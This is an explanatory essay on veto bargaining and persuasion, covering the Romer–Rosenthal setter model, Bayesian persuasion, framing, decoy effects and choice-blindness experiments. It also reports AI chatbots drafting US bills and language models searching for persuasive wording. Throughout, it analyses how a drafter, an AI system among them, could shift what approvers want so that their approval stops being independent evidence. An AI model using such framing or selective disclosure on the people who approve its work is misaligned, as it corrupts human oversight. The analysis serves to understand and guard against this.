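# How the drafters of proposals shape the preferences of those who approve them

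## What approval is supposed to show, and how a drafter can undermine it

In many decisions, one party writes a proposal and another can only accept or reject it. For example, a legislature sends a bill to a president, or a government puts a question to a referendum. Political scientists call this veto bargaining. Cameron and McCarty (2004), in *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining*, include treaties that a legislature may accept but not modify, budgets that a board puts to voters, and a subordinate's suggestion to a superior. The drafter writes the proposal and may be a person, a public body or an AI system. The ratifier can only approve or reject it. The status quo is what stays in force if the ratifier rejects the proposal.

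Suppose a school district wants to borrow money for new classrooms, and the school board picks the amount and puts it on the ballot. Voters who want a smaller loan cannot change the amount. Garrett and McCubbins, in *When Voters Make Laws*, describe this as a Hobson's choice between overcrowded schools and the proposed bond. If the loan passes comfortably, the board will say that the voters wanted it. This claim has some merit, since nobody forced them and they could have voted no. The veto test is the inference that a proposal fits the ratifier's preferences because the ratifier freely approved it and could have vetoed it. People also rely on this test outside elections, for instance when a client signs a contract that a lawyer wrote.

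However, a ratifier may approve something far from what they want because the alternative is worse. Two researchers at Carnegie-Mellon University modeled this problem in the 1970s. With one change, their model also covers a drafter who has helped shape what the ratifier wants.

### The agenda-setter model

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, started from a standard result about majority voting. If two candidates compete by promising levels of public spending, both do best by promising the level preferred by the median voter, who has half the electorate on either side. Romer and Rosenthal objected that in many spending votes a bureau or committee has a monopoly on the proposal, so the median voter cannot hold out for a better one. They assumed that the drafter, whom they called the "setter", wants the largest budget that will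 pass, knows every voter's preferences and faces a single vote.

Policies can be placed on a line, with the status quo at 0 and the drafter's ideal point, the policy the drafter likes best, at 1. (In Romer and Rosenthal's main case, the drafter always wants more money, but they show that giving the drafter an ideal point barely changes the solution.) The ratifier's ideal point is 0.25, and the ratifier judges a policy only by its distance from that point.

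The status quo, 0, is 0.25 away from the ratifier's ideal point, so the ratifier accepts anything up to the same distance on the other side, or from 0 to 0.5. In Cameron and McCarty's general form, a ratifier with ideal point *p*, above a status quo *q*, accepts every proposal between *q* and 2*p* − *q*. The drafter proposes 0.5, the acceptable point nearest to its own ideal of 1. The ratifier says yes but gains nothing, because 0.5 is as far from 0.25 as 0 was. (Romer and Rosenthal assume that an indifferent voter votes yes; a cautious drafter could offer 0.49.) If the ratifier had drafted the proposal, the policy would have been 0.25. The difference is the setter advantage, which the drafter gains because the ratifier can only compare one proposal with the status quo.

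Approval here shows that the ratifier thinks the proposal is no worse than the status quo, but that can be a low standard. Romer and Rosenthal imagine a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge in a community of three voters. The worse the old bridge, the more expensive the replacement that a majority will approve. If the old bridge is bad enough, a majority will approve a replacement so expensive that all three voters would prefer a cheaper one.

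A change in Oregon's school budget rules later allowed a test with real voters. Before 1987, a district whose budget failed at the polls often fell back to zero or very low spending. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed at least the previous year's nominal spending. In *The twilight of the setter?*, Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found that the safety net sharply limited the setter's ability to use the threat of the fallback to win approval for large budgets. If competition had already been pushing budgets to the median voter's ideal, the fallback should have made no difference.

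Counting vetoes won't reveal a strong setter advantage when the drafter has full information, because the drafter never proposes what the ratifier would reject. Cameron and McCarty conclude that a veto nobody uses may still be powerful (it is what held the drafter to 0.5). For the same reason, the veto test can't distinguish a ratifier at 0.25 from a ratifier at 1, since both approve every time. A long record of approval is better evidence that the two sides are close if the drafter has to guess where the ratifier stands. In the models that Cameron and McCarty review, vetoes then do occur if the two sides are far enough apart, so a drafter who guesses and never meets a veto is less likely to be far from the ratifier. This evidence becomes weaker as the drafter's knowledge of the ratifier improves.

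Refusing and waiting does not help the ratifier either. Cameron and McCarty report Primo's 2002 proof that a drafter who can make a new offer after each veto makes the same offer as in a single round, however patient either side is. A drafter can do even better if each accepted proposal becomes the status quo for the next vote. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022) prove that if the space of policies is rich enough, such a drafter gets her favourite outcome from any starting point, even against sophisticated voters. Voters' preferences stay fixed in both models.

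These problems disappear if the ratifier's ideal point is also 1. The drafter proposes 1, which is what the ratifier would have written, so the drafter's monopoly does the ratifier no harm. Matched preferences make it comfortable to leave the drafting to someone else. They also explain the appeal of the veto test. If approval is a sign of matched preferences, it is a reason to stop worrying about who drafts the proposal.

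### When the drafter can move the ideal point

Romer and Rosenthal take the voters' preferences as given, and the setter knows them and chooses a proposal accordingly. The setter can't change the status quo either, because the law generally specifies it, and this greatly limits the setter's power. If the status quo were −0.5 instead of 0, the ratifier at 0.25 would accept the drafter's ideal, 1. Legislators can guard against that by writing a decent fallback into law, as Oregon did with its safety net.

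A ratifier's ideal point can change, and drafters try to move it. Kim, Kim and Van Weelden (2023), in *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining*, remark that in almost all settings where a proposal needs a ratifier's approval, the proposer tries to persuade the ratifier before the decision. They add that policymakers may not start with a developed position, except on the most prominent issues.

Suppose that before the vote the drafter shifts the ratifier's ideal point from 0.25 to 0.5, which closes one third of the 0.75 gap between their ideal points. The range of proposals the ratifier will accept doubles and now runs from 0 to 1, so the drafter proposes 1 and gets it. Before the shift, the ratifier would have vetoed this proposal, because it lies 0.75 from the old ideal point and the status quo lies only 0.25 from it.

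| Ratifier's ideal point at the vote | Share of the gap closed | Accepts up to | Drafter proposes | Distance from the ideal point at the vote | Distance from the original ideal point, 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | none | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | one fifth | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | one third | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | two thirds | 1.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 1 | all | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |

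The ratifier approves the proposal in every row. Until the ratifier's ideal point reaches 0.5, the outcome moves twice as far as the ideal point does, so the ratifier ends up further from the outcome, even when measured from the new ideal point. At 0.5, the outcome matches the drafter's ideal point. Shifting the ratifier's ideal point further changes only how content the ratifier is with the result, so a drafter who cares only about the outcome can stop at 0.5, well before their preferences match. If the drafter continues to 1, the preferences match because the drafter made them match, and anyone who compares the two ideal points on the day of the vote will find nothing wrong.

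The figure of one third depends on where the ratifier starts. If the ratifier's ideal point *p* is between 0 and 0.5, the drafter has to close (0.5 − *p*)/(1 − *p*) of the gap. That is half the gap for a ratifier who is perfectly happy with the status quo, and almost none of it for one who starts just below 0.5. The figure also depends on assuming that overshooting the ideal point is no worse than falling short by the same amount. If the ratifier minds overshooting more, the drafter has to close more of the gap.

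If a ratifier's preferences are fixed, a veto guarantees that they never end up worse off, by those preferences, than under the status quo. Once their ideal point moves, the guarantee holds only for their new preferences. The ratifier who moved to 0.5 has voted for an outcome three times as far from their original ideal point as the status quo is.

The veto test judges the drafter's proposal by the ratifier's preferences. If the drafter helped shape those preferences, approval is no longer independent evidence that the proposal fits. This circularity can arise even when the ratifier approves sincerely, and whether sincere approval should still count in that case is a further question.

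### Wording, options and argument

The model leaves open how a drafter would move an ideal point. The school board could do it through wording. It might describe the loan as money to keep classrooms safe or as a yearly rise in property tax, with the same sums in both versions. If more people vote for one version than for the other, that is a framing effect, a change in choice caused by describing the same options differently. Wording is also the hardest influence for a drafter to give up, because even a board that doesn't want to sway anyone has to choose the words of the ballot question.

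The board could instead influence which options voters compare. Suppose it publishes three building plans, including a lavish one it never meant to carry out, and then puts the middle plan on the ballot. The middle plan may look moderate next to the lavish one, and some voters who would have rejected it alone may come to want it. This tactic is easy to confuse with the setter advantage, since both come from choosing what to offer, but the lavish plan is meant to move the ratifier's ideal point, while the setter advantage works without changing it.

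The board could also argue for its proposal at a public meeting, in a leaflet, or through a chatbot that answers voters' questions one by one. Argument is the most respectable of these methods, and a voter who has not thought about school buildings may welcome it. But it raises the same difficulty for the veto test as the other methods, because if the argument succeeds, the vote measures a preference that the drafter helped to form.

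A good argument and a manipulative one may still differ in what they change. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010), reviewing research on persuasion, distinguish belief-based models from preference-based ones. A voter who learns that the school roof will fail within two years may want a larger loan while still caring about the same things, sound schools and low taxes. A voter who comes to care more about school sports may also want a larger loan, but because their preferences have changed. The two changes look identical on the line, since each moves the voter's ideal point to the right and a larger loan passes.

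Kim and colleagues' model is belief-based. The ratifier is unsure which policy would suit them best, and the drafter can shape what the ratifier learns about it. The drafter's ideal policy passes once the ratifier's expected ideal point reaches 0.5, the threshold given in the table.

This distinction affects how worrying the last column of the table is. An engineer can check whether a roof is about to fail. If it is, then 0.25 was the mistaken ideal point, and the board's leaflet brought the voter closer to what they would have wanted had they known the facts. If the roof is sound, the voter has a clear reason to withdraw the yes. There is no similar way to check a changed want. Changes in beliefs and wants often occur together, since a phrase like "safe classrooms" suggests that the present ones are unsafe and also stirs a feeling, and a vote count can't separate the two.

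### AI drafts in the US Congress

AI systems already write drafts that people with real authority approve. In August 2026 Politico reported that congressional staff and outside groups were using the chatbots Claude and ChatGPT to write bills. According to *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026), an adviser told Politico that the House Office of Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers turn members' ideas into statutory text, spends longer fixing such drafts than it would spend writing them from scratch. Small mistakes can matter a great deal. Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol* mentions drafts that define "state" as the 50 states alone, which would exclude the District of Columbia and tribal nations from federal programmes. The office had 78 attorneys in the first session of the current Congress, and it prepared 30,494 bills in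 the Congress of 2023 and 2024. Gizmodo's *‘It’s Absolutely Terrifying’* reports that requests to the office in 2025 were up 72% on two years earlier, though that figure covers all requests, whether or not a chatbot was involved. Bloomberg Government's *House Conservatives Use ‘Byrd Bot’ AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (2026) describes a purpose-built tool that a group of House Republicans developed to generate text complying with the Senate's rule that provisions in certain budget bills must have a budgetary impact. Members of Congress and their staff can edit what a chatbot gives them, so they are not pure ratifiers, but a person who edits little comes close to being one. Engadget also relays a complaint that staff who draft with AI no longer have to "learn the issue as deeply". This could leave them with less of a view of their own to compare with a draft, though that is a guess about where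 influence might enter. The reports concern errors and workload, and they do not show that an AI draft changed what any member or staffer wanted.

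## A drafter who controls what the ratifier learns

Honest information is the mildest way to move a ratifier's ideal point, and economists can calculate exactly how far it can move that point. Kim and colleagues added it to the agenda-setter model, with a drafter who can't lie but can choose which facts the ratifier learns.

Suppose a school board writes a budget that the mayor can only sign or veto. The right amount depends on how many children will live in the town in five years, which neither side knows. The mayor would want to spend more than now if the number will rise, and less if it will collapse. The board wants a much larger budget either way. It can pay for a forecast and choose what question the forecaster answers and in how much detail. The mayor sees the answer, understands how the board set up the forecast, and uses Bayes' rule to revise her estimate of the future number of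 children before she signs or vetoes the budget.

### When the ratifier accepts

As before, the status quo is at 0 and the drafter's ideal point at 1. Let *x* be the proposal and *t* the ratifier's ideal point, which is now uncertain. Kim and colleagues assume that the ratifier's loss is the squared distance (*x* − *t*)², so a policy twice as far off is four times as bad. Writing E for the average over everything the ratifier thinks possible, the expected loss from the proposal is

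*x*² − 2*x*E[*t*] + E[*t*²].

The expected loss from the status quo is E[*t*²]. The expected loss from the proposal includes the same term, so it cancels, and the ratifier accepts when *x*² − 2*x*E[*t*] is zero or less. For a positive proposal, this means *x* ≤ 2E[*t*], so the ratifier accepts anything up to twice their expected ideal point.

This is the same rule as for a ratifier with a known ideal point, except that it uses the expected ideal point. The ratifier's degree of uncertainty doesn't affect the decision, because it adds the same loss to both choices. The drafter therefore needs to influence only the ratifier's expected ideal point.

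The rule depends on squared losses. Suppose a ratifier thinks there is a 40% chance that their ideal point is 1 and a 60% chance that it is 0. With squared losses, they accept any proposal up to 0.8. If their loss is instead the plain distance from their ideal point, they veto every increase, because each step upwards is more likely to hurt them than to help.

### A forecast with one question

In Kim and colleagues' example, the mayor's ideal point is equally likely to lie anywhere between some negative number and 1. Suppose that number is −0.5 and the board's losses are also squared. The mayor's expected ideal point is then 0.25, the midpoint. Without a forecast, she accepts anything up to 0.5, so the board proposes 0.5 and she approves it.

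Suppose instead that the board commissions a forecast that reveals only whether the mayor's ideal point is above −1/3. It is below −1/3 if pupil numbers will fall so steeply that she would want a deep cut. The whole range is 1.5 long and the part above −1/3 is 4/3 long, so the forecast places her ideal point above −1/3 with probability 8/9. In that case, she knows that it lies between −1/3 and 1, with an expected value of 1/3, and she accepts an increase of up to 2/3. If the forecast places it below −1/3, its expected value is −5/12 and she vetoes any increase.

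The board has raised its proposal from 0.5 to 2/3 but now runs a one-in-nine risk of getting nothing. The forecast still lowers its expected loss from 0.25 (the square of the distance from 0.5 to 1) to about 0.21 (8/9 × (1/3)² + 1/9 × 1²).

The cutoff of −1/3 is best for the board. With a cutoff at *s*, it can propose 1 + *s* after a yes, and its expected loss is [(*s* + 0.5) + (1 − *s*)*s*²]/1.5. This is lowest where 1 + 2*s* − 3*s*² = 0, which gives *s* = −1/3. A cutoff of 0 would let the board pass its ideal budget after a yes, but a yes would come only two times in three, and the expected loss would rise to 0.33. Kim and colleagues prove that no study, however elaborate, does better for the board than the best yes-or-no question. They also show that the board loses nothing if it must fix its proposal before the forecast comes in, since it only makes one proposal above the status quo.

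On average, the mayor's belief does not change. Her expected ideal point is 1/3 after a yes and −5/12 after a no, and the average weighted by probability is 8/9 × 1/3 + 1/9 × (−5/12) = 0.25, the same as before. She doesn't expect to gain from the deal either. After a yes, the proposal of 2/3 is as far from her expected ideal point as the status quo is, and after a no she keeps the status quo.

| What the mayor learns | Proposal | Chance that it passes | Board's expected loss | Mayor's expected gain over the status quo |
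|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Whether her ideal point is above −1/3 | 2/3 | 8/9 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Her exact ideal point, unseen by the board | 2/3 | 4/9 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Her exact ideal point, which the board also sees | Twice her ideal point, up to 1 | 2/3 | 0.44 | 0.17 |

A mayor who privately knew her exact ideal point would face the same proposal, 2/3, but would sign it only if her ideal point was at least 1/3, which happens with probability 4/9. The one-question forecast doubles the approval rate of an identical budget, and she would veto half of the budgets she signs if she knew the pupil numbers exactly. Everything she heard was true, and she reasoned correctly. Her approval is good evidence that the budget looked no worse than the status quo given what the board had let her know.

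The ratifier's vetoes are more informative because she uses them only when her ideal point is below −1/3, where no increase could suit her. After a veto, the board therefore has no reason to propose a smaller increase.

### The limit on honest information

The mayor's average belief stays at 0.25 whatever question the board picks. This follows from a general result in the work that Kim and colleagues build on. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) asked how far someone can influence a rational decision-maker by choosing what she finds out. They showed that the beliefs she may end up with, weighted by how likely each one is, must average to the belief she started with. They also showed that some honest test could produce any spread of beliefs with that average.

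*Bayesian explanations for persuasion* (Little 2023) gives the intuition for why a sender can never systematically raise a rational receiver's belief. If the mayor expected the forecast to raise her estimate on average, she should raise it before the forecast arrives. Any chance of good news for the board must therefore be balanced by a chance of bad news.

A drafter can still benefit, because approval depends on whether the ratifier's belief crosses a threshold. Kamenica and Gentzkow's example is a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants correct verdicts. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. She would acquit everyone without evidence and convict only the guilty 30% with perfect evidence. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that, out of every 100 defendants, incriminates all 30 guilty ones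 and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Each of those 60 is as likely to be guilty as not, so the judge convicts them all.

The judge's average belief in guilt is still 30%, because she puts the chance of guilt at 50% in 60 cases and at zero in the other 40. She gets 70 verdicts right, as many as if she had acquitted everyone without looking at the evidence. She knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to maximise convictions, but convicting is still a best response to the evidence in those 60 cases.

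### When the drafter prefers to reveal nothing

A drafter who can pass what they want without a study won't commission one. If the mayor's expected ideal point is already 0.5 or more, the board proposes 1.

The board also stays silent if the mayor's ideal point can't be below the status quo. The budget she accepts is twice her expected ideal point, so a good forecast would raise it and a bad one would lower it. Sharing forecasts would leave the average budget unchanged but add risk, which the board dislikes.

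A study becomes useful to the board when the mayor might want a cut. The board never has to propose one, so the outcome can't fall below 0, however bad the news is. A forecast that separates out the worst cases therefore does the board little harm if the news is bad, and raises what the mayor will accept if the news is good. In the example, the forecast is worth the risk only if the bottom of the range is below −1/3.

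Persuasion helps the drafter more when the two sides expect to disagree, up to a point. When the mayor's ideal point ranges from −0.5 to 1, the forecast cuts the board's expected loss by only 0.04. When it ranges from −1 to 1, its expected value is 0, and without a forecast the mayor vetoes every increase. A forecast that answers the same question about −1/3 lets the board pass a budget of 2/3 two times in three, which cuts its expected loss from 1 to 0.41. The drafter therefore gains most from controlling information where a bare proposal would have failed. But with an even wider range, from −2 to 1, the forecast's answer is yes less often, and the board's expected loss falls only to 0.60.

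In a summary of their article, Kim and colleagues describe how an interest group could run such a test without doing any research itself. An industry lobby wants less regulation, and a legislator's view depends on how much environmental damage would follow. The lobby can seek the endorsement of a think tank whose leanings everyone knows. If the legislature is fairly friendly, the lobby picks a free-market think tank, such as the American Enterprise Institute, that backs deregulation unless the consequences would be catastrophic. If the legislature is more sceptical, the lobby needs an endorsement that is harder to get, so it picks a more centrist think tank, such as Brookings. Either think tank's endorsement would be sincere, and the lobby influences the legislature by choosing which one to ask.

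The budget example follows the same pattern. If the mayor's ideal point can't be higher than 0.8, the board's best cutoff moves from −0.33 to about −0.21. A yes is then harder to get, and the board can propose only 0.59 after a yes.

### Honest tests and majority votes

A single ratifier who reasons correctly never expects to do worse than the status quo. This protection can fail when a group decides by majority, as in a referendum. Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Persuading Voters*, give an example with three voters and a proposal that will benefit exactly one of them. The winner gains 1.1, the other two lose 1 each, and all three are equally likely to win. Without more information, each expects to lose 0.3, so all three vote no.

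The politician then runs an honest test that identifies one voter who will lose. Each of the other two now has an even chance of being the winner, so each expects to gain 0.05 and votes yes. The proposal passes two to one, whichever loser the test identifies. Before the test, each voter could have worked out that the proposal was certain to pass and that they would lose 0.3 on average.

If the test had identified the winner, the two losers would have voted the proposal down. A unanimity rule would also have blocked it. Alonso and Câmara show that under simple majority the politician's influence never makes a majority better off, and that voters may prefer a stricter rule because it forces the politician to reveal more. For the veto test, this means that when no individual voter has a veto, a majority can freely approve, on true information, a proposal that every voter had reason to fear.

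### Lying, inattention and values

The drafter in these models has to commit to a test and report its result truthfully. If the board instead learned the pupil numbers privately and told the mayor about them, it would claim that they were rising whatever it had learned, so she would ignore it. Little's proof of this covers any sender who always wants the receiver to do more and faces no penalty for lying. Such a drafter needs some way to commit itself in advance.

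Kamenica and Gentzkow list settings where this kind of commitment is realistic. US prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and researchers must register clinical trials in advance if they want to publish in major medical journals. On politics, Little is more doubtful. He thinks election campaigns are under too much pressure to avoid exaggerating, but that commitment is plausible for a media outlet that sets a lasting editorial line. A commissioned study lies between these cases, because the drafter has not committed to anything if they can suppress an unwelcome result.

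The ratifier must also take into account how the drafter designed the test. Suppose the forecaster's yes means only that the mayor's ideal point is above −1/3, but she thinks it means her ideal point is above 0. After a yes, she expects her ideal point to be 0.5, and the board can pass its own ideal budget with probability 8/9. Her average belief rises from 0.25 to about 0.40, although nobody has told her anything false. Something similar may happen with partisan media. Little notes that these media seem to shift beliefs on average and over long periods, which the theory rules out for rational audiences, and suggests that viewers don't fully correct for the bias of what they watch.

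Finally, the drafter can't change what the ratifier cares about. Kamenica (2019) defines persuasion as influence through information, as distinct from changing people's incentives. The model doesn't cover a board that makes the mayor care more about schools, or one that merely describes the same numbers more attractively.

### Why framing escapes the limit

Dütting, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Information Design with Large Language Models*, bring framing into the same mathematics. They define a framing as a message that the sender chooses without regard to the true state of the world, such as a slogan that covers a firm's whole product range. Such a message gives no information about that state to a receiver who knows how it was chosen, but they assume it can still change the belief the receiver starts from. The receiver then updates that belief in the usual way on any honest evidence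 that follows.

This removes the need to balance good news with bad. For the board to pass its ideal budget of 1, the mayor's expected ideal point has to reach 0.5. An honest forecast can achieve this at most two times in three, using a cutoff of 0. A description that moved her expected ideal point from 0.25 to 0.5 would get the budget through every time. She would never see an unfavourable result, and there would be no vetoes to alert anyone.

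Framing also has limits, but they depend on how people respond to words, and no theorem sets them. Dütting and colleagues had two language models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4, search for wording that would sell an outdoor clothing brand to buyers who mainly care about style. Both models improved on the original wording, which came from Patagonia, but neither reached the score that would have been possible if words could induce any belief. GPT-5.2 simulated the buyers by estimating what they would believe. In a check with 55 people, its estimates were close to human judgements, but the check covered only Patagonia's original wording, so it is unclear whether the improved versions would have persuaded real buyers.

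A drafter can also offer ways to interpret evidence that hasn't arrived yet. *Tailored Stories* (Aina 2024) studies a receiver who hears several explanations and, once the evidence is in, adopts whichever fits it best. In one example, a politician tells voters before an election that the system is fair and also spreads the theory that it is rigged. A voter who expected him to win accepts the result as fair if he does, and turns to the rigging theory if he loses because it fits better. Either way, she becomes more confident that he is the rightful winner, which couldn't happen if she reasoned correctly. The politician has to fit each story to the evidence it is meant for, which usually limits how far he can move her beliefs. But if there are only two possibilities and she starts at 50–50, he can make her believe anything.

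A sender gains nothing by releasing evidence in stages to a receiver who updates correctly, but timing can matter when the receiver distorts what they learn. *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) therefore examines a two-step version of the persuasion problem.

How much this matters depends on whether real people update their beliefs as the mayor does. *Fooling Yourself* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants judged which of two suspects had committed a theft. Some clues named a suspect. Others described details of the investigation that had no bearing on who did it, so they should not have changed participants' beliefs. But participants who read these irrelevant clues as part of the story moved back towards 50–50, as though the clues had weakened the evidence they already had. A drafter could exploit this by surrounding unwelcome evidence with irrelevant detail, without hiding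 any facts.

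## Laboratory evidence that people form preferences while being asked

In the models so far, the ratifier has an ideal point, even if it is uncertain or the drafter can move it. Since the 1970s, psychologists have collected evidence that people often have no settled preference until they are asked for one, and that their answer then depends on how the question is asked. If so, a drafter doesn't always have to change an existing preference, because the wording and options of the proposal help create one.

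### Choosing one bet and putting a higher price on the other

Suppose one bet gives a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. Another gives a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. On average they pay almost the same, $3.95 and $3.94. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) showed 173 male students pairs like this, each with a safe bet and a long shot, and asked which they would rather play. After about an hour of other work, the students imagined that they owned a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price they would sell it for.

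Someone who values one bet more should choose it and also ask more for it. The students chose the safe bet about half the time, but in 83% of those cases they later put a higher price on the long shot. Of the 173 students, 127 did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safe bet. When students chose the long shot, they priced the safe bet higher only 6% of the time. They weren't indifferent between the bets, since they reported equally strong preferences whether or not their prices later contradicted their choices.

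Lichtenstein and Slovic attribute the reversals to how people work out each answer. A seller starts from the prize, because it is already in dollars, and adjusts downwards for the odds and the possible loss, usually too little. A prize of $16 therefore leads to a high price. A choice between two bets has no such starting point, and people can compare the odds directly. One student said that choosing and bidding "gave me two different perspectives on the problem".

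Careless answers can't explain this. Suppose each student truly prefers one bet and sometimes slips when choosing or pricing. Let *p* be the chance that a student truly prefers the safe bet. The frequencies of the four possible combinations of answers then determine *p*(1 − *p*), which can't exceed 0.25. The first experiment gave about 0.29, and two later ones also gave impossible values. At *p* = 0.5, the nearest possible case, slips would produce the two kinds of mismatch between choice and price equally often, but one made up 42.5% of all answers and the other 3.1%.

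The form of the pricing question also matters. When 66 other students named the most they would pay for a bet, instead of the least they would sell it for, the predicted reversal was less common, occurring in about half of the cases where they had chosen the safe bet. This experiment used different bets, but Lichtenstein and Slovic had expected the drop because sellers tend to overprice long shots more than buyers do.

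Lichtenstein and Slovic then tested 14 students with real money, a roulette wheel and three rounds of practice and reminders. The students still priced the long shot higher in 56% of the cases where they had chosen the safe bet. In one transcribed interview, a student had chosen the safe bet three times but priced it at 400 points and the long shot at 550. An experimenter could sell him the long shot for 550, swap it for the safe bet he prefers, and buy that back for 400. He would have lost 150 points and gained nothing, and this cycle, known as a money pump, could start again. The researchers interviewed 11 of the 14 students about their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed one only after hearing about the money pump, and two insisted that their original answers were right.

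Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* found the same reversals among casino customers in Las Vegas, in an experiment that included bets that lose money on average.

Slovic generalised from results like these to what psychologists call preference construction. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) summarises this as the idea that people often form a preference on the spot from the framing, the comparisons on offer and other cues, instead of looking it up in a stable ranking. A constructed preference can still be consistent, as when the student in the transcript priced the safe bet at 400 points all three times. Repeating a question in the same form is therefore a poor test of whether a different form would change the answer.

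The experiments don't rule out that the students had a single preference all along and were bad at turning it into a price, but a drafter could exploit the inconsistency either way. Voters in a referendum choose between a proposal and the status quo, and never name the amount they would like to spend. If people use different parts of the same information for choosing and for naming an amount, they may approve a school loan that doesn't fit the figure they would have named. The agenda-setter model uses a ratifier's ideal point to calculate what they will accept. That calculation is less secure if people work out the two answers differently. A gap between what voters approve and what they say they want is also weak evidence of manipulation, because the change of question could produce it alone.

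### Adding an option that nobody wants

Adding an option can also change how people choose among the others. *Deviations of rational choice* describes an experiment by Simonson and Tversky in which 36% of people preferred a nice pen to $6. When another group could also choose a plain pen, only 2% took it, but 46% chose the nice pen. This is the attraction effect, in which an inferior option, or decoy, makes the option it resembles more popular. People with a fixed ranking of the money and the nice pen would have no reason to choose differently because a pen they didn't want was available.

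The attraction effect could help drafters, who often control the list of options, but it is much less reliable than the preference reversal. *The Limits of Attraction* (Frederick, Lee and Baskin, 2014) reports 19 studies in which people chose between things they could see, taste or recognise, such as fruit, hotel rooms, films and soft drinks. Each study had between 68 and 681 participants, and none showed an attraction effect. In one, adding a watered-down grape drink reduced the share choosing the normal grape drink from 53% to 39%, although the fall was not quite statistically significant. The paper also reports failed attempts to reproduce five earlier studies that had found the effect with realistic options, two of them by Simonson and Tversky.

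Frederick and colleagues suspected that the decoy effect depends on describing options in numbers. They offered 507 people a safe gamble and a risky one, with or without a decoy that was slightly worse than the risky one. When the odds were printed as percentages, the decoy raised the share choosing the risky gamble from 14% to 28%. When a shaded wheel showed the same odds, the share barely moved, from 24% to 26%. In a second experiment with 791 people, the decoy raised the share from 21% to 37% with numbers and from 34% to 35% with wheels.

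These figures also show a framing effect. Without any decoy, replacing the percentages with a wheel raised the risky gamble's share from 14% to 24% in one experiment and from 21% to 34% in the other. A drafter who wanted people to choose the risky gamble could have done nearly as well by using the wheel as by adding a decoy.

Huber and colleagues, who first reported the attraction effect, replied that it should not appear when people already have strong preferences, can't easily see that the decoy is worse, or find the decoy repellent. Some of the realistic studies may have one of these problems (one used a mouldy orange), but a drafter's proposals may too. More recently, *Probabilistic functionalism as a limiting condition for robustness* reported that the strength of the effect depends on how well the manipulated feature predicts the outcome people care about. This suggests people partly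 treat a decoy as a clue and adapt when the clue is useless.

There is little evidence that a decoy effect would occur with the school board's three building plans. The lavish plan is a decoy in this sense only if it is plainly worse than the middle one, such as by costing more and providing fewer classrooms. Even then, the effect is more likely if voters compare figures in a table than if they look at drawings of the buildings.

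### Defending answers that someone else wrote

Researchers at Lund University in Sweden went further than the studies of bets and pens by replacing people's answers. In their original experiment, people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the experimenter sometimes handed them the other photograph and asked why they had picked it. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time and often explained a choice they had not made. The researchers called this choice blindness.

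Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, applied the method to moral opinions. They asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). A glued slip of paper then reversed the meaning of some statements but left the ratings in place. Someone who had agreed that governments should not monitor email on a large scale now appeared to agree that they should. Participants read three answers aloud and explained them, without being told that two had been reversed. 69% missed at least one reversal. Three raters who read the transcripts without knowing the original answers agreed that 53% of participants had clearly argued against their earlier view at least once.

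In the final stretch of Sweden's 2010 election campaign, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues tried to change how people meant to vote (*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, 2013). They asked participants for their voting intention and their views on 12 issues that divided the left and right coalitions, such as petrol tax. While each of 113 participants filled in the form, the experimenter secretly completed another that favoured the opposing coalition, then stuck it over the original. These participants explained about four altered answers each and corrected 22% of them. They then added up the score with the experimenter, and 92% accepted a total that placed them in the opposing coalition.

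When participants stated their voting intention again, it had moved an average of 15.9 mm towards that side on a 100 mm scale. Among 47 people with unaltered forms, it moved 1.7 mm. Hall and colleagues conclude that 48% of participants were open to changing coalition, compared with at most 10% in the polls. But that figure includes about 18% who were undecided at the start. A stricter count is 29%, counting only the 10% who switched sides and the 19% who went from supporting a coalition to being undecided. Participants stated these intentions minutes after the trick, before the experimenters revealed it, and the study did not record how anyone voted.

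Later studies reproduced the choice blindness but not the change in votes. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (2017), Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues had magicians perform the paper trick on 56 people in Buenos Aires before Argentina's 2015 presidential run-off, and ran an online version with thousands more. In *Depolarizing American voters* (2020), Strandberg, Olson and colleagues altered Americans' 2016 comparisons of Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump so that the answers looked more moderate. Most participants explained why they were so open-minded, but their overall ratings of the candidates did not differ from a control group's.

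| Study | People with altered answers | Altered answers they noticed or corrected | Effect on overall political choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall and colleagues, Sweden, in person | 113 | 22% | Voting intention moved 15.9 mm, against 1.7 mm in the control group |
| Rieznik and colleagues, Argentina, in person | 56 | 40% | Nobody switched candidate |
| Rieznik and colleagues, Argentina, online | 2,472 | 45% | 5% changed their voting intention, against 3.9% in the control group (not significant) |
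| Strandberg and colleagues, US, in person | 69 | 12% | No difference in ratings of the candidates' competence |
| Strandberg and colleagues, US, online | 405 | 41% | No difference in which candidate people favoured |

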